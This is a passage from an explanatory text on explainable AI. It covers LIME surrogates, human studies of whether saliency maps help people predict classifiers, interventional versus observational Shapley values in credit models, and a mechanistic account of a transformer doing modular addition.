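Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω penalizes complexity, and here it rules out any stand-in that uses more than a chosen number of patches.

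In the following invented example, a photo of a husky on snow has only two patches.

| Visible patches | Classifier's output for "wolf" | Weight in the fit | Stand-in's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and dog | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Snow only | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Dog only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The best stand-in is

g = 0.20 + 0.64 × snow + 0.04 × dog

so LIME would highlight the snow. The stand-in's largest error is 0.08, for the copy that least resembles the photo and therefore counted least. It also misses an interaction. Uncovering the dog raises the classifier's output when the snow is visible and lowers it when the snow is hidden, but in the stand-in it always adds 0.04.

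These weights describe the learned function near one photo. They contain no information about the mechanism, because LIME only runs the classifier and records its outputs. They also don't show why snow matters, which depends on the 20 training photos. The students needed to know something about wolves to see that a classifier relying on snow will fail elsewhere.

LIME works on text too, by removing words instead of greying out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online discussion posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent of held-back posts right. The explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the headers of the posts. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent on web pages about the two subjects. A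 version trained without many of these accidental clues did worse on the held-back posts (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69.0 per cent).

The LIME paper also tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses, by applying it to small models that used at most ten words for any one text. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. But it can only find features that correspond to the patches or words it removes. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photos "retro", for example, greying out patches won't reveal this, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

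People who have seen a few explanations usually want a rule that covers new inputs, but the rule they infer can be badly wrong. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examines a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. SHAP, another feature attribution method, gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 in one sentence. A reader might infer that more strongly positive words, such as "flawless", would score at least as high, but only 3.1 per cent of them did. To make the rule right 90 per cent of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen it to any score between −0.01 and 1, which means little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive classification.

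### Prediction as a test of understanding

The students' answers about snow show that they noticed something about the classifier, but not whether they could use what they noticed. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter test. They argue that people find a linear classifier interpretable because they can picture it and predict its output for any input. On their account, we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output correctly, so they measure understanding by this ability, which they call simulatability.

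They recruited 1,150 people online and based their results on the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied five images together with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some people also saw explanations while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. Otherwise, a map that simply encoded "wolf" could let people predict perfectly without learning anything about the classifier.

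The score for an explanation method is

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

where f(x) is the classifier's answer for a new image x. The numerator is the probability that someone who has studied K images with explanations predicts that answer, and the denominator is the same probability for someone who studied them without. The correct label for the image does not appear in the formula. An overall score, called Utility, combines the three sessions. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

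Colin and colleagues used three tasks. The first repeated the husky and wolf problem with a similar biased classifier. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a network that often confused kit foxes and red foxes classified photos of them from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heat maps from different attribution methods, which mark the parts of the image that mattered to the output. Four methods (Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input) start from how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn, and Grad-CAM draws a coarse map from the activity in a late layer of the network. A seventh group saw no maps, and an eighth saw maps of whatever was eye-catching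 in the image, regardless of the classifier. The table gives each group's accuracy in the third session, in per cent, and its overall Utility.

| Maps during study | Huskies: accuracy | Huskies: Utility | Leaves: accuracy | Leaves: Utility | Foxes: accuracy | Foxes: Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 1 | 78.6 | 1 | 58.8 | 1 |
| Eye-catching areas | 61.4 | 0.95 | 80.2 | 1.02 | 48.5 | 0.94 |
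| Saliency | 73.3 | 1.06 | 82.4 | 1.13 | 58.2 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 1.15 | 85.3 | 1.11 | 58.3 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 1.20 | 86.3 | 1.13 | 61.4 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 1.34 | 82.4 | 1.10 | 54.1 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 1.22 | 82.9 | 1.10 | 55.1 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 67.9 | 1.06 | 79.5 | 1.05 | 62.6 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves in the third session from 62.9 to 84.1 per cent. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped by more than chance would explain. The gains on leaves were smaller, and different methods did best. Saliency was one of the weakest methods on huskies but tied for first on leaves, while Grad-CAM's gain on leaves was too small to rule out chance. No method helped on foxes.

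The fox maps might have failed because they were unfaithful to the network. To check, the researchers deleted the pixels that each map marked as most important and measured how far the network's score fell. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less, so a good deletion score can't replace testing whether the maps help people. Faithfulness may still matter, because the measure depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, and other researchers test faithfulness differently, for instance by checking whether a map changes when an untrained network replaces the trained one.

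Colin and colleagues think the maps failed because they show which part of an image matters but not what about it matters. A map might highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the network responds to their width or their pointed tips. In the husky task, the highlighted regions were easy to tell apart because only one contained snow. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. Three tasks are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits the results better than one based on the maps' faithfulness.

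### Incomes and film reviews

People had similar trouble with classifiers that didn't use images. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates on two neural networks. One used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME and a method that compares each input with a typical example, or prototype.

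In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the network's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without explanations and then with them. The counterfactual test is similar to the what-if questions that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski use to test understanding.

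LIME improved predictions on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. Prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, from about 63 per cent. No other result was clearly different from zero, and on film reviews no method clearly helped. Even these two gains are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons and about one in 20 would pass their threshold by luck. The students also always worked without explanations first, so practice may have contributed.

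One failure shows that the explanations could give students a condition that was enough for an output without telling them whether it was necessary. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method explained this with the single word "bittersweet", meaning that similar sentences containing the word would very probably get the same output. The altered sentence had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and several other changes. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help students predict that the output would become negative.

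The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after explanations they rated highly, though the data could not rule out a modest link. This fits Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's warning about the mere sense of understanding.

### Predicting a model by knowing something else

Prediction is a good test of understanding only if people can't pass it without understanding the model. But the easiest way to predict an accurate classifier's outputs is to know the right answers. Someone who had never heard of the husky classifier could have predicted eight of its ten outputs in the 2016 study by naming the animal in each image.

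Hase and Bansal dealt with this by choosing inputs so that the network was right on half of them. Anyone who always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. Colin and colleagues did the same for huskies and foxes but not for leaves, because they didn't expect ordinary people to know the plant families. People could still have learned to tell the leaves apart while studying them, and if the classifier was usually right, this would have helped them predict its decisions. Part of the gain on leaves may therefore come from learning about leaves rather than understanding the classifier.

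In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person might understand: the right answers to the task, the model's answers, and where the two differ. They reviewed 32 papers that tested people with explanations and found that every measure of understanding concerned one of these. A study of how well people make decisions with a model's help measures their understanding of the task and may reveal little about whether they understand the model.

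A person can also predict a model's outputs by knowing the data instead of the model. For each new input, they might recall the most similar example they studied and give its output. This works as long as new inputs resemble old ones, so *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark of explanations for language models, tests predictions on questions that differ systematically from the ones studied.

A rule about the model may also hold only for ordinary inputs, like the onlooker's rule about rooms in the rent example. Suppose one student thinks the husky classifier responds to snow, and another thinks it responds to any light area at the bottom of a photo. They will make the same predictions for most photos of wolves and huskies, but different ones for a husky on pale sand, where the second student would probably be right. A good score is therefore stronger evidence of understanding if the test includes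 inputs on which rival accounts of the model disagree.

### Having the formula and predicting badly

The claim would also fail if people could understand a model without being able to predict it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported four relevant experiments with 3,800 people. The participants used a linear model to estimate what flats in New York had sold for. Some had a model with two input features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model with eight. Half of each group saw the formula, and half saw only the model's inputs and outputs. Everyone saw the same flats and, on ordinary flats, the same predicted prices.

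In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten flats and then guessed what the model would predict for others. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The people with the eight-feature formula had a complete, exact description of the learned function on the screen. They could have predicted any output exactly with a calculator and a minute's work. Their poor guesses show that they couldn't use the formula in their heads, which limited their understanding but is different from not knowing what the model does.

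The gap between knowing a mechanism and predicting its outputs is much wider for large networks. An engineer might know which internal features a network computes and how they combine, and still need more than a lifetime to work out one output by hand. Letting the engineer use a computer would make the test useless, because anyone can predict a model's output by running it. A better test of whether someone knows the mechanism would be to have them predict what happens if part of the network is removed, before they try it. Predicting outputs correctly on ordinary inputs is therefore evidence that a person understands the learned function, but a low score is weak evidence that they don't understand the mechanism.

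### Knowing when the model is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether seeing the formula helped people notice the model's mistakes. Their models added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the rest of the flat was like. One invented flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who had seen the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who hadn't.

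The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. In a fourth, some participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people did worse again if they saw the formula. The researchers found no significant difference among those who saw the warning.

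Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason why explanations may not help people spot mistakes. An explanation computed only from the model contains no information about the right answer beyond what the model's output provides, so someone who has seen the output can use the explanation to find errors only by adding their own knowledge. In their example, an alien who can't read human languages learns that a model files texts containing the word "basketball" under sport. The alien now knows something about the model but still can't tell whether the model's classification is right.

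The students who stopped trusting the husky classifier knew that snow is not part of a wolf, which the alien doesn't know. The people pricing flats presumably knew that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom flat, but many seem not to have thought of it until they were warned. So relevant knowledge isn't enough if the explanation draws attention away from it.

### Whether a stand-in only rationalizes

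Some critics think that methods like LIME could not provide understanding even if people used them well. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who call the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold". In their view, an explanation produced after the fact need not give the actual reasons for a prediction, and leaves people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as follows:

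1. The stand-in does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. The stand-in's outputs sometimes differ from the original's.
3. If both of these are true, the stand-in probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, such explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and, like Rudin, thinks a stand-in must be wrong somewhere. He rejects the third because scientists learn from models that are false in the same ways. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted each other. No gas is like this, but a student who learns the law understands something about why pressure rises with temperature. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food.

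Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. Fleisher argues that idealizations make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors make little difference, and remove real influences that would hide the pattern of interest. He finds all three functions in LIME, which uses a simple linear equation, greys out patches that hardly matter, and leaves out what would happen if the input changed drastically.

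He concedes that the methods of the time often gave conflicting results about which features mattered to the same output, and that some were easy to fool. Successful uses might therefore be rare. He argues only that using stand-ins does not rule out understanding in principle.

Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but someone looking at a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how far from the original photo it still holds. The failed rule about positive words shows how easily they could apply it too broadly. But anyone with access to the classifier can run it on thousands of new altered copies of the photo and measure the stand-in's errors, whereas few biologists can test a model of bats so easily.

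In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez also defends approximate models but is more critical of LIME. He compares approximate models to a subway map, which distorts distances so that passengers can follow it but must show the right lines, stations and intersections. In his view, an approximate model should fit the original well enough for its purpose and be easy for its intended users to understand, and those users should be told where it fails.

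Páez thinks LIME gives only a "functional" understanding of how inputs relate to outputs. Generalisations drawn from changing inputs and watching the outputs have a weak basis, and may fail when new data differ from old. He wants people to grasp how the model works, and thinks approximate models can help them do so. The result for positive words supports his worry about generalising. But his alternative has much the same limit if the approximate model is, for example, a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs. The tree may cover more inputs than LIME's equation, but it contains no more information about the steps inside the network.

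Whether a stand-in is a rationalization depends on what it is meant to describe. The equation for the husky photo is approximately true as a description of how the classifier's output changes when patches of the photo are removed, and anyone can measure its errors. The critics are right if someone presents it as the classifier's mechanism, because nothing inside the classifier multiplies the presence of snow by 0.64. The students who answered "snow" had learned something true about the classifier's outputs, but nothing about how Inception's early layers respond to a pale background.

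## Explaining one loan decision: the model's rule or the pattern in the data

When a bank refuses someone a loan because its model rated them a high risk, the applicant may want to know what counted against them. One method, LIME, could help by fitting a simpler model that approximates the bank's model for inputs similar to the applicant's. But Shapley values, which divide one output among the input features, have become a default tool for feature attribution, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The two main ways of calculating them can give different results about whether a feature counted at all.

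### Dividing one output among the features

The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members in 1953. Suppose the members join one at a time. The amount each adds to the earnings can depend on who has already joined, so each member receives the average of what they add over all possible orders. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised the idea in machine learning in 2017 with SHAP, the method that produced the score of 0.48 for the word "memorable". SHAP treats the input features as the members and divides among them the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output.

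Suppose a model's average output is a 10 per cent risk of default, and it returns 30 per cent for one applicant. We would expect an output of 18 per cent if we knew only the applicant's income, and 14 per cent if we knew only their debts. If we add income first, it contributes 8 points and debts contribute the other 12. If we add debts first, they contribute 4 points and income contributes 16. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes 12 points and debts contribute 8, which add up to the 20-point difference between this applicant's output and the average.

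For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, so with two features it is always one half. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually examines only a sample of them.

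### What to put in place of a missing feature

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in values for debt when it calculates v for income alone. It runs the model many times with different debts and averages the outputs. The result therefore depends on whose debts it uses.

The interventional method draws them from all applicants, whatever their income:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

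The observational method draws them only from applicants with the same income:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's values for the known features, and E for an average. If the features are independent of each other, the two methods give the same result.

They can differ sharply if the features are correlated. For example, the model f = x₁ uses only x₁, a measure of an applicant's debts, and does not use x₂, the number of credit cards they hold. The two features are jointly normal with correlation 0.9, and each has been rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1. Among people with x₂ = 1, the average of x₁ is 0.9, which gives the following values of v.

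| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Debts (x₁) | 1 | 1 |
| Cards (x₂) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the interventional method, debts add 1 in either order and cards add nothing, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. With the observational method, debts add 1 if they come first and 0.1 if they come second, for an average of 0.55. Cards add 0.9 if they come first and 0 if they come second, for an average of 0.45. The observational method gives almost half the credit to a feature the model never uses.

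The 0.45 is calculated correctly, because someone who knew only how many cards the applicant holds could predict the model's output fairly well. But it would mislead an applicant who took it as a reason to close some accounts.

### Setting an input and leaving the rest alone

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional method is the right one for explaining a model. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the values someone enters into the program. Having more cards may lead to more debt, or both may have a common cause, but the program's output depends only on the values entered. To find out what one input does, we should therefore set it to a value and let the others vary as they usually do. The interventional method fills in missing features this way, and the only causal knowledge it requires is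 that a program's inputs cause its output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational average but calculated the interventional one, which they treated as an easier approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate the observational average more closely. Janzing and colleagues think this made SHAP worse because the interventional average was the right one to use. Recent releases of widely used SHAP software calculate the interventional average by default.

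Janzing and colleagues also compared the methods on linear models, defining the correct value as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean. The interventional values came closer to the correct ones, but this is the same quantity that the interventional method calculates for a linear model. The comparison therefore illustrates their argument without adding independent evidence for it.

The main objection to the interventional method is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. For example, it may combine one applicant's age with another's work history to produce a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to using the method in risk management for this reason, arguing that it can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

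Suppose loan applicants report whether they have a mortgage and whether they make mortgage payments. Half answer yes to both questions, and the other half answer no to both. Model A returns 1 for anyone with a mortgage and 0 for everyone else. Model B does the same, except that it returns 5 for someone who has a mortgage but makes no payments. The models agree on every applicant so far. For someone who answers yes twice, the interventional values of the mortgage and payment answers are 0.5 and 0 under model A, but 1.5 and −1 under model B. The observational values are 0.25 and 0.25 under both models.

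The interventional values reflect a real difference between the two learned functions, and a bank would want to know about it in case someone fills in the form wrongly. But the difference didn't make model B treat any actual applicant differently from model A. The observational values avoid the impossible input, but they are the same for model A, model B and a model that uses only the answer about payments.

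People may not notice the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that fills in each missing feature separately, which produces even more impossible combinations. Analysts in the study rated this variant the clearest.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third way to fill in missing features, using knowledge of how the features affect each other. For example, if an applicant earns more, their ratio of debt to income falls, so income affects the output directly and through the ratio. Counting both effects comes closer to describing what would happen if the applicant found a better job. But someone has to supply the causal relationships, which the model doesn't contain.

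### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither method is right in general. The choice depends on whether someone wants to explain the model, which calls for interventional values, or the data, which calls for observational values.

As their example of explaining the model, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then reset up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

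This result follows from the arithmetic. In a linear model, the interventional value is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its mean. Resetting the feature to its mean changes the score by exactly this amount, and the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear score. The experiment does show why observational values would serve applicants badly, since resetting a feature that the model ignores achieves nothing. It doesn't show that applicants could follow the advice. The features included age, for instance.

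For their example of explaining the data, Chen and colleagues took measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a Lasso, a linear model whose penalty, like the one in the rent example, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. They ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, and at each point in the ranking the observational method had found more of the 40 genes.

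A biologist choosing genes for further tests doesn't want to miss one because the Lasso happened to keep a correlated one instead. The observational method is one way to avoid this, and another is to train an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated features. Chen and colleagues found that interventional values for the Elastic Net worked about as well as observational values for the Lasso. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. With either method, genes that merely correlate with the 40 can also get credit, so the ranking is a shortlist for experiments.

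In a third example, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They left body mass index out of the model, but its observational values still showed it to be important. They suggest that such values could help reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed. They acknowledge that a simpler check of which features correlate with the sensitive one could also do this.

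Refused applicants usually can't run the bank's model, which rules out the interventional method. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a network to estimate Shapley values from a table of inputs and a model's outputs, without access to the model. They trained it on synthetic datasets for which they could calculate these values. They aim only for estimates that are true to the data, because different models, such as A and B, can give the same outputs but have different Shapley values. Such an estimate might show an applicant which features usually go with refusals, but it can't show which ones this bank's model used.

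### What a Shapley value leaves open

Even an interventional Shapley value may not tell applicants what would happen if they changed something. Suppose a model estimates risk from debts alone, and it gives an applicant 30 per cent when the average is 10 per cent. Because debt is the only feature, its Shapley value is the full difference of 20 points. That value depends only on the applicant's output and the average, so the applicant can't infer from it that paying off some debt would lower their estimated risk. If the model's risk curve peaks at a slightly lower level of debt, paying off a little would raise the estimate, even though the Shapley value for their current debt is 20 points.

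Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Colin and colleagues tested on huskies and foxes.

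Suppose someone has to decide from the attributions alone whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Let p be the probability that they answer correctly when the output rises, and q the probability when it falls, each for whichever model is hardest for them. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof works by changing the model far from the input in question. If the model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, such changes can give a feature any attribution at all without affecting what the model does nearby.

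The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions showed how the output responded to small changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the network's slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Linear models are an exception to the theorem, which is why the LendingClub scores changed exactly as the interventional values predicted.

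The remedy is to answer the what-if question directly by running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing any of ten features by 5 per cent would move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A bank could do this in moments, and it would need far fewer runs if the applicant asked about only one change.

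### Other models that fit as well

The bank could also have trained a different model on the same records. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. If the bank trains the model 20 times, changing only the random numbers used in training, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the ratio first in the rest. In the United States, lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, so the reason an applicant receives could depend on those random numbers.

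Caraker and colleagues call a ranking of features faithful if it matches the model, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it orders every pair. They proved that no ranking can have all three properties if equally good models rely on correlated features in opposite orders. A stable and complete ranking must put those features in one order, which is wrong for some of the models. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. They found unstable attributions in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

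Averaging doesn't help the refused applicant, though, because the bank used one model to make the decision, and the average could give a large share of the importance to a feature that this model hardly uses. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for measuring importance, distinguishes three things a measure might describe: one trained model, the procedure that produces the models, or the relationship between features and outcomes in the population. Instability across retraining is a problem for someone studying the population, but it doesn't make an explanation of the bank's model wrong.

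In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, suggest studying all the good models together. They choose a reference model and collect every model of a given type whose expected error is at most ε higher. For each one, they calculate

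reliance = error with the feature scrambled / error with the feature intact

Scrambling a feature gives each person someone else's value for it. A reliance of 1 means the model doesn't need the feature, and 2 means its error doubles without it. The lowest and highest reliance in the collection show how little and how much a good model can depend on the feature.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula for predicting reoffending. They trained models on the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County to predict its scores for violent reoffending. Among models with an error within about 10 per cent of the reference model's, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, previous offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. A model of this type can therefore reproduce the scores well without race or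 sex, but not without the other three features.

They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS. This assumes that their collection contains a model that relies on these features, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. We also can't tell where in the range COMPAS lies, and the difference between 1.00 and 1.56 might matter a great deal to a defendant.

Such measures can also change when the data change slightly. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports this instability in existing measures of importance across all good models. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested popular methods for interpreting whole models and found that the interpretations were less stable than the models' predictions. They found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its interpretations,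 so good accuracy is no reason to trust a ranking of features.

### From the model to the data

Attributions can still support conclusions about the data under certain conditions, which Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) set out in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon. An auditor checks the model against what they already know and may care how it behaves on impossible inputs, which a scientist trying to learn from the model should ignore.

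A scientist can learn from the model because of what training aims at. If a model minimises squared error, the best it could possibly do is return

m(x) = E[ Y | X = x ]

the average outcome Y among cases with inputs x. This function describes the population, whichever model someone trains. A question about the population is therefore suitable if m, together with knowledge of how the features are distributed, would be enough to answer it. A good model can then stand in for m.

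In their example, a researcher called Laura wants to know how pupils' grades in mathematics vary with their grades in Portuguese. A linear model that uses only the Portuguese grade has a squared error of 16.0, and a neural network that uses all the available information about each pupil reduces this to 8.9. Nobody can read the answer off the network's weights. But Laura can take all the pupils with a given Portuguese grade and average the network's predictions for them, because

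E[ Y | Portuguese grade ] = E[ m(X) | Portuguese grade ]

This is the observational way of filling in the other features. The interventional way would give every pupil the same Portuguese grade, even where that creates a combination of grades that hardly any pupil has, and she generally couldn't use the resulting average to answer her question.

Laura also has to estimate how wrong her answer could be, because the network only approximates m and she has a limited number of pupils. Her answer is precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a 20-point scale, but very uncertain outside this range, where there are few pupils. The error estimate assumes that training would produce m on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues say she can't test. Researchers often have no error estimate for observational Shapley values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*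 names two software packages that calculate feature importance from these values but don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

Even with unlimited data, a scientist would have to decide what "important" means. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three kinds of importance for predicting an outcome. Suppose the risk of default really equals x₁, the applicant's debts, plus noise, and that we measure importance by how much a feature reduces squared error.

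| Question | Debts (x₁) | Cards (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the feature help on its own? | 1 | 0.81 |
| How much does it add to the other feature? | 0.19 | 0 |
| What is the average of the two (the Shapley value)? | 0.595 | 0.405 |

All three rows correctly describe the same population. Knowing how many cards someone holds helps a lender only if the lender doesn't know that person's debts. *Null importance* (2026) likewise argues that a feature's score of zero is evidence of irrelevance only if the measure fits the scientific question and the way the data arose.

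None of these numbers measures what would happen if people changed. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that supervised models capture associations, so Laura can't conclude that tutoring in Portuguese would improve a pupil's mathematics. Similarly, an observational value for asthma in the pneumonia data would partly reflect the care hospitals gave patients with asthma. A model can sometimes help estimate a causal effect, for example if its features include everything that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, but the researcher needs to know from other sources that they do.

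## A small network whose algorithm is known: modular addition

LIME and Shapley values come from running a model on altered inputs, so they can't distinguish two models that compute the same function by different steps. To learn which steps a model uses, researchers have to look inside it. Many have practised on small networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

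In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Each of the two inputs runs from 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

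The network is a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind large language models. It turns each number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. A step called attention combines the embeddings of the two numbers, and a layer of 512 simple units, called neurons, processes the result. The network then scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

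### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by adding their angles. The same method works for a smaller sum, 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7. Seven numbers spaced evenly around a circle are w = 2π/7 radians apart, or about 51 degrees.

The embedding represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

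3 → (cos 3w, sin 3w) = (−0.90, 0.43)

6 → (cos 6w, sin 6w) = (0.62, −0.78)

The attention step and the neurons then combine the two numbers, using the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 9 on the circle. It is also the position of 2, because seven steps lead back to the same point, so the network never has to work out a remainder. Finally, a third identity gives the score of each candidate answer c:

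score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

For c = 2 this is cos(7w) = 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could make the network choose it. The network avoids this by using several circles and adding up their scores. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k steps further round than the one before, so w becomes 2πk/113. The right answer gets the maximum score on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on another. The table shows the effect for 3 + 6 modulo 7.

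| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
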